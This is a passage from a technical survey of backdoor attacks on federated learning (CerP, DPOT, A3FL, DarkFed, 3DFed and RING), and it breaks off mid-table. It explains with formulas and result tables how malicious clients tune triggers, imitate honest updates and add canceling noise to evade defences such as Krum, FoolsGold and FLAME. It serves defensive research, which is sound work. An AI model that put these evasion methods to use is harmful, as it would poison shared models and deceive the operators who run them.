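The bracket contains the loss on ordinary examples with their true labels $y$ and the loss on triggered examples with the target label. The term weighted by $\alpha$ is the distance penalty, meant to get the update past defences such as Krum and the trimmed mean, which cannot exclude a model very close to an honest one without also excluding honest clients. The term weighted by $\beta$ penalises similarity between the malicious clients' models and is meant to evade FoolsGold. The constraint keeps the trigger within a distance $\varphi$ of its initial form $\tau_0$, so it stays recognisable as the pattern the attacker chose.

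In each round, the malicious clients first adjust the trigger so that the model they have just received gives the target label to as many triggered examples as possible. They stamp the adjusted trigger on part of their data, train with the full objective and submit the results. The attacker keeps the final trigger to use on the finished model.

### Why the trigger affects the size of the update

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that some backdoors require larger updates than others. In their word-prediction task, teaching the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" required an update with a norm of 53.3. The norm rose to 89.5 when the target was the rarer word "palatable" and fell to 37.3 for the common "amazing". Replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" in the original sentence halved the norm to 26.7. A model needs less retraining when the phrase is rare in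 its training data or when it already predicts the target word fairly often. In image tasks, *Color Matters* (2026) finds that even the trigger's colour affects whether a federated backdoor succeeds.

Lyu and colleagues turned this into a pair of bounds. They ask how much further a triggered input would have to change before a clean model gave it the output that the backdoored model gives. If $\epsilon$ is that extra change, the length of the malicious client's update in any one layer of the network satisfies

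$$a\,\|\epsilon\| - r \;\le\; \big\|L_i - G^t\big\|_{\text{layer}} \;\le\; b\,\|\epsilon\| + r' .$$

The factors $a$ and $b$ depend on the network's weights and the data. The remainders $r$ and $r'$ come mostly from ordinary training and shrink as the model converges. Near convergence, the lower bound means that an attacker must change the model to plant a backdoor unless $\epsilon$ is zero, in which case the clean model already gives the target label. The upper bound, which holds with high probability, limits how much the update can grow. Tuning the trigger reduces $\epsilon$ and so lowers this limit.

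A classifier with a single weight vector $w$ shows why tuning the trigger keeps the change to the model small. Suppose the classifier assigns the target label when the score $w \cdot x$ is above zero, and a triggered input $x$ has length 4. With an arbitrary trigger, the score is −8, and the smallest change to $w$ that raises it to zero has length 8/4, or 2. If the attacker tunes the trigger until the score is −2, a change of length 2/4, or 0.5, is enough. Further tuning might make the score positive, and then the attacker would not have to change the model at all.

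The proofs avoid LIE's weak point, its need for IID data, but they assume fully connected layers and gradients of limited size. The CIFAR-100 experiments used ResNet-18, which is made mainly of convolutional layers, so the bounds explain why tuning should help but do not predict how much. The idea that tuned triggers are more effective is older than its use in federated learning. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) cites earlier work on centralised training in which a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern calculated to mislead a model on many inputs, made a better trigger than a plain square.

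### CerP against thirteen defences

Lyu and colleagues tested CerP against 13 defences on non-IID versions of CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and LOAN, a collection of 887,380 loan records used to predict credit risk. In each round the server selected 20 clients from 100, or from 80 on LOAN, and at most four of the 20 were malicious. Lyu and colleagues chose this limit because several of the defences are designed for cases in which under a quarter or under half of the clients are malicious. The defences included Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean, FoolsGold, FLTrust and RFA, which combines updates by taking their geometric median. They did not include FLAME or RFLBAT.

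The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-100 as percentages. In the Sybil attack, the malicious clients all train on the same fixed trigger and don't try to disguise their updates. DBA splits a fixed trigger among the malicious clients.

| Defence | Sybil | DBA | LIE | CerP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.03 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 90.76 |
| Multi-Krum | 88.08 | 88.17 | 2.57 | 99.34 |
| Bulyan | 87.48 | 5.59 | 37.67 | 99.74 |
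| Trimmed mean | 56.72 | 3.85 | 9.39 | 90.24 |
| RFA | 73.39 | 11.60 | 6.61 | 81.80 |
| FoolsGold | 72.73 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 91.48 |
| FLTrust | 77.32 | 63.55 | 5.52 | 94.58 |

On CIFAR-100, CerP had the highest success rate in every row, but the undisguised attack came close in several and already defeated most of the defences. Against Krum, the undisguised attack succeeded 89.03% of the time, so CerP's disguise added less than two percentage points. The undisguised attack also succeeded 72.73% of the time against FoolsGold, which should have caught clients training on an identical trigger. CerP's clearest gain was against the trimmed mean, where its rate was 33 percentage points higher.

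The difference between the two attacks was sharper on LOAN. Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean, the median and FoolsGold reduced the Sybil attack's success rate to 0%, while CerP succeeded at least 99.97% of the time against all of them. The Sybil attack already reached 100% under RFA, FLTrust and the defences based only on adding noise, so CerP could not improve on it there.

Lyu and colleagues report that CerP preserves main-task accuracy, and it did under most defences, but not under Krum. With Krum, the global model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 70% under the two attacks that failed, compared with 63.03% under CerP and 61.15% under the Sybil attack. When Krum picks a malicious update, the global model learns nothing from the honest clients in that round. An operator who knew what accuracy to expect might notice CerP's seven-point drop.

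### Which part of CerP does the work

Lyu and colleagues also removed one component of CerP at a time and repeated the LOAN and Fashion-MNIST experiments. These are some of the success rates, in per cent.

| Dataset and defence | Without trigger tuning | Without distance penalty | Without similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOAN, Krum | 0 | 99.98 | 99.98 |
| LOAN, Bulyan | 0 | 99.98 | 99.98 |
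| LOAN, FoolsGold | 0 | 99.96 | 99.96 |
| LOAN, FLTrust | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Krum | 64.67 | 62.46 | 94.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum | 70.36 | 90.75 | 90.53 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FoolsGold | 99.55 | 99.83 | 99.80 |

On LOAN, trigger tuning accounts for all of CerP's advantage. With both penalties but a fixed trigger, the attack failed completely under every defence that had stopped the undisguised Sybil attack. With the tuned trigger, removing either penalty alone left the attack as effective as before. The similarity penalty is meant to defeat FoolsGold, but it did not help when the trigger was fixed, and the tuned trigger defeated FoolsGold without it. This is probably because a tuned trigger leaves the model little to learn, so each malicious client's update reflects mainly its own ordinary data, which already differ from the other clients' data.

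The distance penalty mattered on Fashion-MNIST under Krum, where the attack succeeded 62.46% of the time without it, compared with 94.75% when only the similarity penalty was missing. Trigger tuning mattered about as much in that case. Under Multi-Krum, tuning still made a visible difference, but the distance penalty did not.

The similarity penalty has the weakest support. Lyu and colleagues say that removing it lowers CerP's success rate against FoolsGold, but on LOAN the rate fell only from 99.97% to 99.96%. This may be partly because the penalty compares the clients' whole models, which all contain the same global model and so point in nearly the same direction, whereas FoolsGold compares updates. They also gave both penalties a very small weight in every experiment, and a larger one might have had more effect. They did not repeat the test on CIFAR-100, so the penalty may have contributed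 to CerP's 19-point gain over the Sybil attack under FoolsGold there.

The penalties can also weaken the attack. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, found that CerP quickly reached a success rate of 100% on the malicious client's own model but a much lower one on the global model after averaging. They partly blamed the limits on how far the local model may move, which also limit its contribution to the average. Their attacker had compromised one client in 100, with ten selected per round, so it was absent from most rounds, while CerP's attackers could make up a fifth of every round. They also gave every attack they compared the same square trigger in the corner of the image, which may have left CerP less room for tuning than intended.

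### Tuning the trigger and training normally (DPOT)

If the trigger accounts for most of a backdoor's effect, an attacker might not need to alter the training procedure. Zhang, Gong and Reiter (2024) used this idea to build DPOT, the attack described in *Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning*. They assume that every client has to train inside a trusted execution environment, protected hardware that proves to the server that the client ran the correct software. The attacker can then change a client's data but not its loss function or its finished update. CerP would be impossible under these conditions because it adds penalties to the loss function.

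In each round, the attacker searches for a trigger that already makes the current global model output the target label. DPOT first finds the pixels that the model's output is most sensitive to, wherever they are in the image, and then adjusts their values. On CIFAR-10, the trigger covers 25 of an image's 1,024 pixels. The malicious clients add it to half of their images, change those images' labels to the target, and train as usual.

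Zhang, Gong and Reiter show with a linear model why the resulting update looks honest. Suppose that a share $p$ of the loss comes from triggered data. The malicious client's gradient is then

$$g_{\text{mal}} = (1-p)\,g_{\text{benign}} + p\,g_{\text{trigger}} .$$

With a squared-error loss, $g_{\text{trigger}}$ is proportional to the model's error on the triggered data. If the trigger already produces the target label, that error is close to zero, leaving the benign gradient, shortened but pointing in the same direction. A server that measures cosine similarity can then detect almost nothing. Real networks are not linear, and triggers only partly succeed in advance, so some of $g_{\text{trigger}}$ remains.

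They tested DPOT on four image datasets with about 5% of clients malicious and every client taking part in every round. Its final success rate was above 50% under all nine server rules they tried, including FLAME. To measure how much of this success came from poisoning, they did a separate run in which every client trained honestly and the attacker only tuned a trigger on each round's global model and tested it on the next round's model. The table compares the success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent and averaged over all rounds, and includes their results for a fixed trigger. The FLAIR defence checks whether the signs of an update's components agree with those of the previous global update.

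| Server's rule | Tuned trigger, no poisoning | Tuned trigger with poisoning (DPOT) | Fixed trigger with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 51 | 99 | 88 |
| FoolsGold | 36 | 98 | 88 |
| RFA | 46 | 98 | 81 |
| Median of each weight | 49 | 96 | 47 |
| Krum | 24 | 90 | 88 |
| FLAIR | 46 | 51 | 14 |
| FLAME | 51 | 56 | 18 |

Under most of these rules, a tuned trigger misled even a clean model about half the time. Lyu and colleagues had called such a trigger difficult to obtain in practice, but these triggers partly succeeded. Poisoning added at least 47 percentage points under the first five rules, which supports the DPOT authors' view that the malicious updates entered the global model. It added only five points under FLAIR and FLAME, where DPOT beat the fixed trigger by a wide margin mainly because its trigger already worked on a clean model. This does not hold for every dataset,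 since on FEMNIST poisoning raised the average success rate under FLAME from 36% to 86%. The effect can also be larger late in training than the average over all rounds suggests. In the last five rounds on CIFAR-10, poisoning raised the rate under FLAME from 28% to 60%.

An adversarial example is an input altered to mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had pointed out that a backdoor with an added pixel pattern is a weaker attack than an adversarial example, because the attacker has to interfere with both training and the input, and could achieve the same result by altering the input alone. Tuned triggers combine the two attacks, so their success rate can be high even when a defence has removed the backdoor. A server that detected and removed every malicious update would still have shown a success rate of about 50% for DPOT's triggers on CIFAR-10. To judge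 the defence, one has to subtract the rate on a model trained without any poisoning, as the DPOT paper does. Published success rates for tuned triggers, including CerP's, usually come without this comparison.

Tuned triggers also work only on inputs that the attacker can alter. They therefore lack the advantage of a semantic backdoor, which other people can activate without knowing it.

### Triggers that survive later training (A3FL)

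A trigger tuned to one round's global model may stop working as honest clients keep training. Zhang, Jia and colleagues designed A3FL to prevent this. The attacker cannot predict how the global model will change, since that depends on other clients' data and on the server's defence, so it prepares for an unfavourable case. It makes a copy $G'$ of the global model and trains the copy to give triggered inputs their true labels, as a server might do if it had discovered the trigger. It then chooses the trigger to work on both models:

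$$\min_{\tau}\; \ell(G^t;\,x\oplus\tau,\,\hat y) + \lambda\,\ell(G';\,x\oplus\tau,\,\hat y),$$

where $x \oplus \tau$ is an input stamped with the trigger. The attacker repeats the two steps in turn, so the copy keeps unlearning the latest version of the trigger. The malicious client then trains on the triggered data with the same settings as an honest client and no penalty for distance.

On CIFAR-10 with norm clipping and one compromised client out of 100, A3FL succeeded 99.75% of the time, while the four other attacks, including CerP, succeeded at most 13.9% of the time. With five compromised clients, A3FL's success rate was still above 80% a thousand rounds after the attacker stopped, while the other attacks soon fell below 50%. The simulated unlearning mainly made the backdoor last longer. In a test with 20 compromised clients and plain averaging, A3FL reached 100% with or without it.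 A thousand rounds later, the rate was 84.65% with unlearning and 69.01% without it, so even an ordinary tuned trigger was fairly durable in this test.

Zhang, Gong and Reiter could not reproduce A3FL's advantage. In their tests on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, A3FL ended with an attack success rate of 48.9%, while DPOT and even a fixed trigger reached 100%. A3FL tunes the trigger's colours but keeps its shape and position fixed in one corner, and they conclude that an attacker should tune all three. The timing of the attack may also have contributed. They attacked from the first round, whereas the A3FL experiments began the attack at round 1,900 of 2,000. The A3FL paper had also reported that attacks with only one or two compromised clients did worse early in training.

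Later papers disagree about how closely a trigger should be tied to the main task. *SPA* (2025) trains the backdoored model to represent triggered inputs much as it represents ordinary ones. It finds that this weakens the backdoor, especially with a fixed trigger, and compensates by tuning the trigger towards the target class. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that fixed patterns and adversarial perturbations tie the backdoor too closely to the main task, so that honest updates dilute it, and tunes the trigger to separate the two. *DOPA* (2025), an attack for a single malicious client, instead simulates several clients with different data and training settings and looks for one trigger that works on all their models.

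The A3FL paper also recorded which updates Krum selected over the 100 rounds of an attack, and the results do not suggest that tuned triggers succeed by hiding the attacker better. Krum selected malicious updates more often when the trigger was fixed, and it selected only two updates from each tuned-trigger attack, including CerP. The fixed-trigger attacks still had lower success rates, while A3FL's rate rose quickly to 100% once Krum had selected one of its updates. In this experiment the tuned trigger helped because the attacker needed so few accepted updates, so a defence that admits a malicious update only occasionally may still be too permissive.

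## Imitating honest updates without seeing them or having their data (DarkFed)

The attacks described so far train on genuine data for the main task, which fake clients lack. A fake client that trained in the usual way on other data would damage the model's accuracy, and the operator would notice. Without task data, the attacker also cannot work out what an honest client would have sent, as CerP does, or estimate the honest average from its own clients' models, as LIE does. It has only the global models from rounds in which the server selects at least one fake client. Li and colleagues designed DarkFed (IJCAI 2024) for an attacker in this position.

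Earlier attacks without data were untargeted. In *Fabricated Flips*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) considered cases such as a study of a rare disease that patients join anonymously, where an attacker could neither obtain medical records nor find participants to compromise. Submitting random weights did not work, since Multi-Krum accepted fewer than 7% of such updates. Instead, they used the global model to generate images that it could not classify confidently, or that it did not assign to a chosen class, and trained on those images with the chosen class as their label. This reduced accuracy about as much as attacks that relied on real data or honest updates. Planting a backdoor without data is harder because the attacker has to leave main-task accuracy intact.

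### Training on unrelated or random images

DarkFed's fake clients train on a shadow dataset, which can be any images the attacker is able to scrape from the web or generate. These images have no correct label for the main task. A traffic sign, for example, belongs to none of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. The global model still gives every image ten scores, one for each class, and the fake client can use these scores in place of labels. It trains its model $L_i$ to reproduce the global model's scores on ordinary shadow images and to give the target label $\hat y$ when an image carries the trigger $\tau$:

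$$\ell_{\text{shadow}} = \sum_{\text{clean}} \ell\big(L_i(x),\,G^t(x)\big) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell\big(L_i(x+\tau),\,\hat y\big).$$

Li and colleagues attribute the preserved accuracy to the first sum, because matching the scores requires only small adjustments to the model. They think the backdoor works with unrelated images because the model only has to connect the trigger with a label, and the rest of the image matters little.

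DarkFed first tested this outside federated learning by fine-tuning a single clean model. It used classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images, and tried each dataset as shadow data for the others. It also used three sets of meaningless images, made by choosing every pixel at random. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Shadow data | CIFAR-10 model | CIFAR-100 model | GTSRB model |
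|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| GTSRB | 99.81 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | 98.36 | 96.72 | 99.35 |
| Uniform noise | 93.19 | 95.45 | 97.99 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 79.63 | 75.25 | 83.54 |

Main-task accuracy was at most about one percentage point lower than when the attacker used the task's own data. High-variance noise worked almost as well as real pictures, but low-variance noise reached an attack success rate of only 79.63% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues suspect that the low-variance images were too similar to each other. The results for uniform noise fit this explanation. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, and if they clipped values outside that range, the three kinds of noise had actual standard deviations of about 0.43, 0.29 and 0.20, in the order of the table.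 Attack success fell in the same order on all three tasks.

The method suits triggers that the attacker adds to an image. A semantic backdoor, whose trigger is a natural feature such as a green car or racing stripes, would still require real pictures of that feature because random noise does not contain it.

### Penalties that imitate honest updates

Training on $\ell_{\text{shadow}}$ alone would produce suspicious updates. In DarkFed, all the fake clients start from the same global model and train on the same shadow images, so they would send almost the same update. Li and colleagues therefore add three penalties to the loss, a method they call property mimicry. Writing $\Delta_i$ for the fake client's update, the full objective is

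$$\ell_{\text{shadow}} + \lambda\Big[\,\|\Delta_i\| + \big(\cos(\Delta_i,\ \hat G^{t+1} - G^t) - c\big)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i}\big(\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_j) - c\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\hat G^{t+1}$ is a forecast of the next global model, $j$ indexes the other fake clients, and $c$ is the cosine similarity the attacker expects between two honest updates. A single weight, $\lambda$, applies to all three penalties.

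#### Length

The norm penalty $\|\Delta_i\|$ shortens the attacker's updates, and a magnitude test does not flag short updates. The attacker therefore does not need to know how long honest updates are. Li and colleagues took the penalty from FedProx, a training method in which every honest client uses such a penalty to limit the accuracy lost to non-IID data.

Huang and colleagues had tried to match a particular length, using a penalty equal to the length of the malicious update minus the length of the global model's last step. That step is already fixed when the client trains, so subtracting its length does not change which update minimises the loss, and the formula acts as a plain norm penalty. The last step would also be a poor guide to the length of honest updates. Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, found that the average of $M$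 clients' updates shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so an average over 20 clients would be less than a quarter as long as a typical single update.

#### Direction, from a forecast of the global model

Distribution tests compare an update with honest ones that the attacker cannot see. Li and colleagues reject the idea of simulating honest clients by training on the shadow data, because the resulting updates might point in a very different direction from real ones. Training would also barely change the simulated clients' models, since the score-matching loss is already at its minimum when the local model equals the global model.

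DarkFed instead extrapolates from the global models the attacker has received, using double exponential smoothing, a standard way to forecast a series that has a trend. The attacker keeps two running averages of every weight:

$$s_t = \gamma\,G^t + (1-\gamma)\,s_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = \gamma\,s_t + (1-\gamma)\,r_{t-1}.$$

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest value counts. If a weight rises steadily, its running average $s_t$ lags behind it, and $r_t$, the running average of $s_t$, lags twice as far. The difference $s_t - r_t$ therefore measures the lag. Adding it to $s_t$ recovers the current value, and rescaling it gives the change per round:

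$$\hat G^{t+1} = (2s_t - r_t) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(s_t - r_t).$$

Suppose a weight has risen by 1 in every round and now stands at 10. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $s_t$ is 9 and $r_t$ is 8. The first bracket gives 10 and the second term adds 1, so the forecast is 11. Forecasting every weight this way gives an estimate of the next global step, $\hat G^{t+1} - G^t$, which the penalty uses in place of the honest updates.

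Li, Wan and colleagues (2022) had proposed using the same forecast as a defence in *Shielding Federated Learning*. In their method, Robust-FL, the server forecasts the global model and rejects local models that lie far from the forecast. They tested it on handwritten digits with half the clients training on false labels. After 30 rounds, accuracy was below 45% when $\gamma$ was less than 0.3, 96% at 0.8, and 83% at 0.9.

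The DarkFed paper cites Robust-FL as evidence that the forecast predicts honest models well. But Robust-FL only measures how far each local model is from the forecast, and even a forecast that repeated the last global model would be fairly close to honest ones. DarkFed has the harder requirement that the forecast point in the right direction.

The forecast also needs global models from consecutive rounds, and the attacker receives a round's model only if the server picks at least one fake client. If 20 of 100 clients are fake and the server picks 20 at random each round, this happens in more than 99% of rounds. If only five are fake, the attacker misses the global model in about a third of rounds.

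#### Similarity between fake clients

The pairwise penalty is meant to defeat consistency tests. DarkFed compares updates, as FoolsGold does, whereas CerP's equivalent penalty compares whole models. DarkFed also squares the gap from a target value, which discourages pairs that are too different or too similar.

This disguise makes the attack weaker. Suppose $k$ fake clients send updates of equal length, all at right angles to each other, and each update moves the model equally far in one shared backdoor direction. Each update's component in that direction can then be at most $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its length. Four such clients can therefore move the model only twice as far in that direction as one client acting alone, whereas four clients sending identical updates could move it four times as far. The attacker may avoid part of this loss because a neural network can store the same behaviour in different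 weights, so the fake clients need not all push in one direction.

### Why the target cosine is zero

Li and colleagues set $c$ to 0 for every dataset. They rely on Wan, Hu and colleagues (2022), whose paper is also called *Shielding Federated Learning* but proposes a different defence. Wan, Hu and colleagues gave clients equal amounts of IID data and recorded the highest cosine similarity between any two honest updates in each round. This maximum fell sharply to about 0 after several rounds. They attribute the drop to honest gradients approaching zero as the model converges.

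Honest updates probably become almost perpendicular because the direction that all clients share fades as the model converges, leaving the parts specific to each client's data. If those parts are unrelated, they will be almost perpendicular, as unrelated vectors with millions of coordinates nearly always are. Shrinking alone cannot explain this, because a vector's length does not affect its cosine with another.

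Other measurements partly support the choice of 0. Charles and colleagues trained a model to predict the next word in posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, treating each author as a client. With 50 clients per round, the updates were on average almost perpendicular, as they were in their other tasks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found the same with images. However, *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) reports nearly identical directions when 20 clients trained on IID data with federated averaging, and less similar ones when the data were non-IID. The right target therefore depends on the system, and DarkFed's attacker has no honest updates to measure it from.

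Even where the average similarity is close to 0, individual pairs can be far from it. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) plots the cosine similarities among 20 clients, 16 honest and four running the 3DFed attack. One pair of honest clients had a cosine of −0.54 and another had 0.77, while the malicious updates all had cosines of about −0.08 with each other. Tests that look for unusually high or low similarity would not flag −0.08, but the cosines between malicious updates varied less than those between honest ones. DarkFed's pairwise penalty pushes its fake clients towards a similar uniformity, which a server could in principle test for.

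DarkFed also uses the same target for two different comparisons. Suppose every honest update is the sum of a shared step and its own unrelated part. If two honest updates have a cosine of 0.04 with each other, each has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$ with the shared step, which the forecast is supposed to predict. An attacker that aims for a cosine of 0 with the forecast would then follow the direction of training less closely than honest clients do. This difference might help FLTrust, which weights each update by its cosine with the server's trusted update. If the trusted update followed the shared step, a fake client that met its target exactly would receive almost no weight. Li and colleagues did not test DarkFed against FLTrust.

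With a target of 0, the forecast penalty may have little effect. An update that serves only the backdoor is probably unrelated to the next global step, so it would be nearly perpendicular to that step even without the penalty. The pairwise penalty has more to correct, because the fake clients' updates would otherwise be almost identical. Removing the penalties one at a time could show how much each contributes. Lyu and colleagues ran this kind of test on CerP, but Li and colleagues did not run one on DarkFed. Li and colleagues write that existing defences would easily stop shadow-data training without the penalties, but they do not report a federated experiment that tests this.

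### Results against five server rules

Li and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 20 of them fake. The server selected 20 clients in each round. The fake clients used traffic signs as shadow data for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tasks, and CIFAR-100 images for the traffic-sign task (GTSRB). Li and colleagues avoided using one CIFAR dataset as shadow data for the other because the two are fairly similar. The attack success rate approached 100% within about 20 rounds on the CIFAR tasks and 10 on GTSRB. Main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on the CIFAR tasks and by one to three points on GTSRB.

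On CIFAR-10, the DarkFed paper also compares its attack with model replacement and 3DFed, both of which used genuine task data. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

| Server's rule | Model replacement | 3DFed | DarkFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.16 | 99.85 | 99.18 |
| Norm clipping | 97.93 | 98.71 | 99.20 |
| FLAME | 9.74 | 99.89 | 98.51 |
| RFLBAT | 8.84 | 96.18 | 99.18 |
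| FoolsGold | 9.77 | 98.51 | 98.52 |
| Average | 45.09 | 98.63 | 98.92 |

Li and colleagues count plain averaging as one of the five defences, although it does nothing to stop an attack. Model replacement averages 45.09% across the five because it almost always succeeds against plain averaging and norm clipping and almost always fails against the other three.

DarkFed matched 3DFed without any task data, which matters more than its 0.29-point lead on average. That lead comes from RFLBAT, where DarkFed is three points ahead. Li and colleagues suggest that RFLBAT rejected some of 3DFed's backdoored updates because 3DFed uses other updates as decoys. Against the other four rules, 3DFed did slightly better on average. The overall lead is also too small to mean much, since the paper reports two success rates for DarkFed under FLAME with 20% fake clients, and they differ by more than that. One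 is 98.51%, and the other, from a test of different attacker shares, is 98.96%.

The target cosine may explain why FLAME's clustering failed. If honest updates are nearly perpendicular, every honest pair has a cosine distance of about 1, and fake clients that meet the target of 0 are equally far apart. Clustering by angle then has little basis for separating fake clients from honest ones. FLAME's clipping also doesn't help if the norm penalty has already kept the fake updates short.

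DarkFed also worked with only 5% fake clients. Under FLAME, its success rate was then 95.85% on CIFAR-10, 94.30% on CIFAR-100 and 99.94% on GTSRB. An average of one fake client took part in each round, and nearly three-quarters of rounds had at most one. The pairwise penalty, which needs two, can therefore have mattered only occasionally, and most of the success must have come from the rest of the attack. Li and colleagues do not report DarkFed's results below 5%, although they argue for fake clients partly because other attacks fail at 1%.

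Random images also worked in the federated setting, though less well than traffic signs. With the high-variance Gaussian noise as shadow data, DarkFed's success rate on CIFAR-10 was close to 90%, and main-task accuracy stayed at about 90%. Some of the difference may be due to the noise images themselves, which had already done slightly worse on a single model.

All these experiments started from a pretrained global model that had nearly converged and, on CIFAR-10, was already 90.15% accurate. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker only has to plant a backdoor near convergence, and a real attacker could wait until then. But the late start makes every part of the attack easier. The fake clients have an accurate model whose scores they can copy, honest updates are more likely to be nearly perpendicular, and later training does less to remove the backdoor. In the first rounds, when honest updates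 resemble each other more, a target of 0 would make the fake clients stand out. Huang and colleagues saw a similar dependence in their own attack, which was weak until the global model became good enough to guide image generation.

Li and colleagues infer from DarkFed's high success rates that the server accepted its updates, but they do not report how often it did. An attack can do serious damage even when most of its updates are rejected, as Huang and colleagues found for an untargeted attack called Min-Max when they recorded the share of malicious updates that passed Multi-Krum and Bulyan. DarkFed's results therefore show that the defences it was tested against failed to keep the backdoor out, but not how well its updates were disguised. *MARS* does not measure this either, although four of its authors had also worked on DarkFed. In that paper, Wan and colleagues name DarkFed among the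 attacks that defeat existing defences, but they test others, including model replacement, CerP and 3DFed.

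## Coordinated attackers: noise that cancels, decoys and feedback (3DFed)

CerP and DarkFed fix the strength of their disguises before the attack starts, so an attacker who does not know the server's tests has to guess how much disguise is enough. In 3DFed, published in 2023, malicious clients work as a group and adjust their disguises after each round, based on signs in the new global model of whether the server accepted their updates.

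Li and colleagues designed 3DFed to attack servers that run several kinds of test at once. They argue that earlier attacks needed more information about the system than a real attacker would have, and that many optimised for a single objective, so they fail when a server tests updates in several ways. 3DFed combines a training loss that limits the size of the malicious updates, noise that makes the colluders' updates look different from each other, and decoy updates. They report that the full combination evades DeepSight, FoolsGold, FLAME, FLDetector and RFLBAT.

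### Constrained training and decoys

The backdoor training is conventional. According to a survey by Li (2025) in *Information Fusion*, the malicious clients add a pixel pattern to the corners of some images, then train with a loss that keeps the norm of the poisoned update close to that of a benign one. This loss uses the same idea as constrain-and-scale and helps the update pass magnitude tests.

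*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the decoys target defences that compress updates before comparing them. RFLBAT, for example, keeps only the two directions in which the updates vary most, and the clients influence which directions those are.

Decoys could exploit this, as a small example shows. Suppose 16 of 20 clients are honest and send nearly identical updates, while two malicious clients send backdoored updates that differ from the honest ones by 2 in one direction. The variance in that direction is 0.36, which is enough to make it the main direction of variation if the updates differ little in other directions. Now suppose the remaining two clients are also malicious and send decoys, each 6 away from the honest updates in a direction of its own. The variance in each decoy's direction is 1.71, so the analysis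 keeps those two directions and discards most of the backdoor's. After this compression, the backdoored updates are very close to the honest ones. The server may well remove the decoys, but the attacker does not need it to accept them.

A client that sends a decoy cannot send a backdoored update in the same round. According to Li's survey, 3DFed depends heavily on having enough malicious clients, and it is inefficient because the attacker has to train auxiliary models as well as the backdoored ones.

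### Noise that cancels in the average

CerP and DarkFed use a penalty during training to keep the colluders' updates from resembling each other, whereas 3DFed adds noise, which it calls a noise mask, to the updates. Independent noise would hide the resemblance but would also end up in the global model. Colluders can avoid this by choosing noises that sum to zero.

Let $b$ be the backdoored update that $k$ colluders have in common, and let client $j$ send

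$$\Delta_j = b + \zeta_j, \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} \zeta_j = 0 .$$

The sum of their updates is $kb$, the same as it would be without noise. In the earlier three-weight example, the two attackers wanted to send (3, 0, 2) twice but instead sent (3, 1, 2) and (3, −1, 2), whose average is still (3, 0, 2).

One way to obtain such noises is for each colluder to draw a random vector $z_j$ and subtract the group's mean. If the vectors $z_j$ are independent with an expected squared length of $N$, each resulting noise has a squared length of about $\frac{k-1}{k}N$, and any two of them have a cosine of about $-\frac{1}{k-1}$. This negative cosine offsets the similarity that comes from sharing $b$. Writing $B$ for the squared length of $b$, and assuming that the noise is unrelated to it, the cosine between two colluders' updates is

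$$\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) \approx \frac{B - N/k}{B + \frac{k-1}{k}N} .$$

The cosine equals 1 without noise and reaches 0 when $N = kB$. Independent noise could bring it close to 0 but never exactly to 0.

For four colluders, a cosine of 0 requires each update to be twice as long as $b$. If the server clips updates to a fixed length, $b$ can be at most half that length, so the disguise limits the attacker as much as DarkFed's pairwise penalty does.

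*MARS* reports cosines of about −0.08 between 3DFed's malicious updates, which fits this arithmetic. Noise that sums to zero gives every pair of colluders the same cosine, and that cosine is slightly negative if the attacker adds a little more noise than needed.

The noise cancels only if the server accepts the whole group in the same round and gives its members equal weight. If the server drops one of four colluders, the other three contribute $3b$ minus the noise that the missing client would have added.

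### Hiding in privacy noise (RING)

In some federated systems, honest clients also add noise to provide differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a published result can reveal about any one training example. Each client limits the influence of every example on its update and adds Gaussian noise before sending the update. A smaller privacy budget, $\epsilon$, means stronger privacy and more noise.

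Earlier work had treated this noise as a protection against backdoors, since it drowns out weak signals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, found that it also helps attackers hide. Malicious clients that skip the required noise produce a strong backdoor, but their updates are often conspicuous. Adding the noise weakens the backdoor, but many defences can then hardly tell malicious updates from honest ones.

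The RING attack gives the colluders noise that resembles privacy noise but sums to zero across the group, because the attacker subtracts the mean as described above. The backdoor can come from any existing method, because RING changes only the noise. The attacker does not need to know which defence the server runs.

The main experiments used three image datasets and Sentiment-140, a collection of tweets labelled positive or negative. The server selected 30 of 120 clients per round, six of them malicious. RING's success rate averaged 90.3% across the four datasets and six defences, compared with 57.5% for malicious clients that added ordinary privacy noise and 51.9% for those that added none. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, on MNIST with $\epsilon = 5$. MESAS compares updates on six statistics, FreqFed clusters them by their frequency components, and FLShield has clients vote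 on one another's models.

| Server's rule | Ordinary noise | No noise | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 96.56 | 99.95 | 99.98 |
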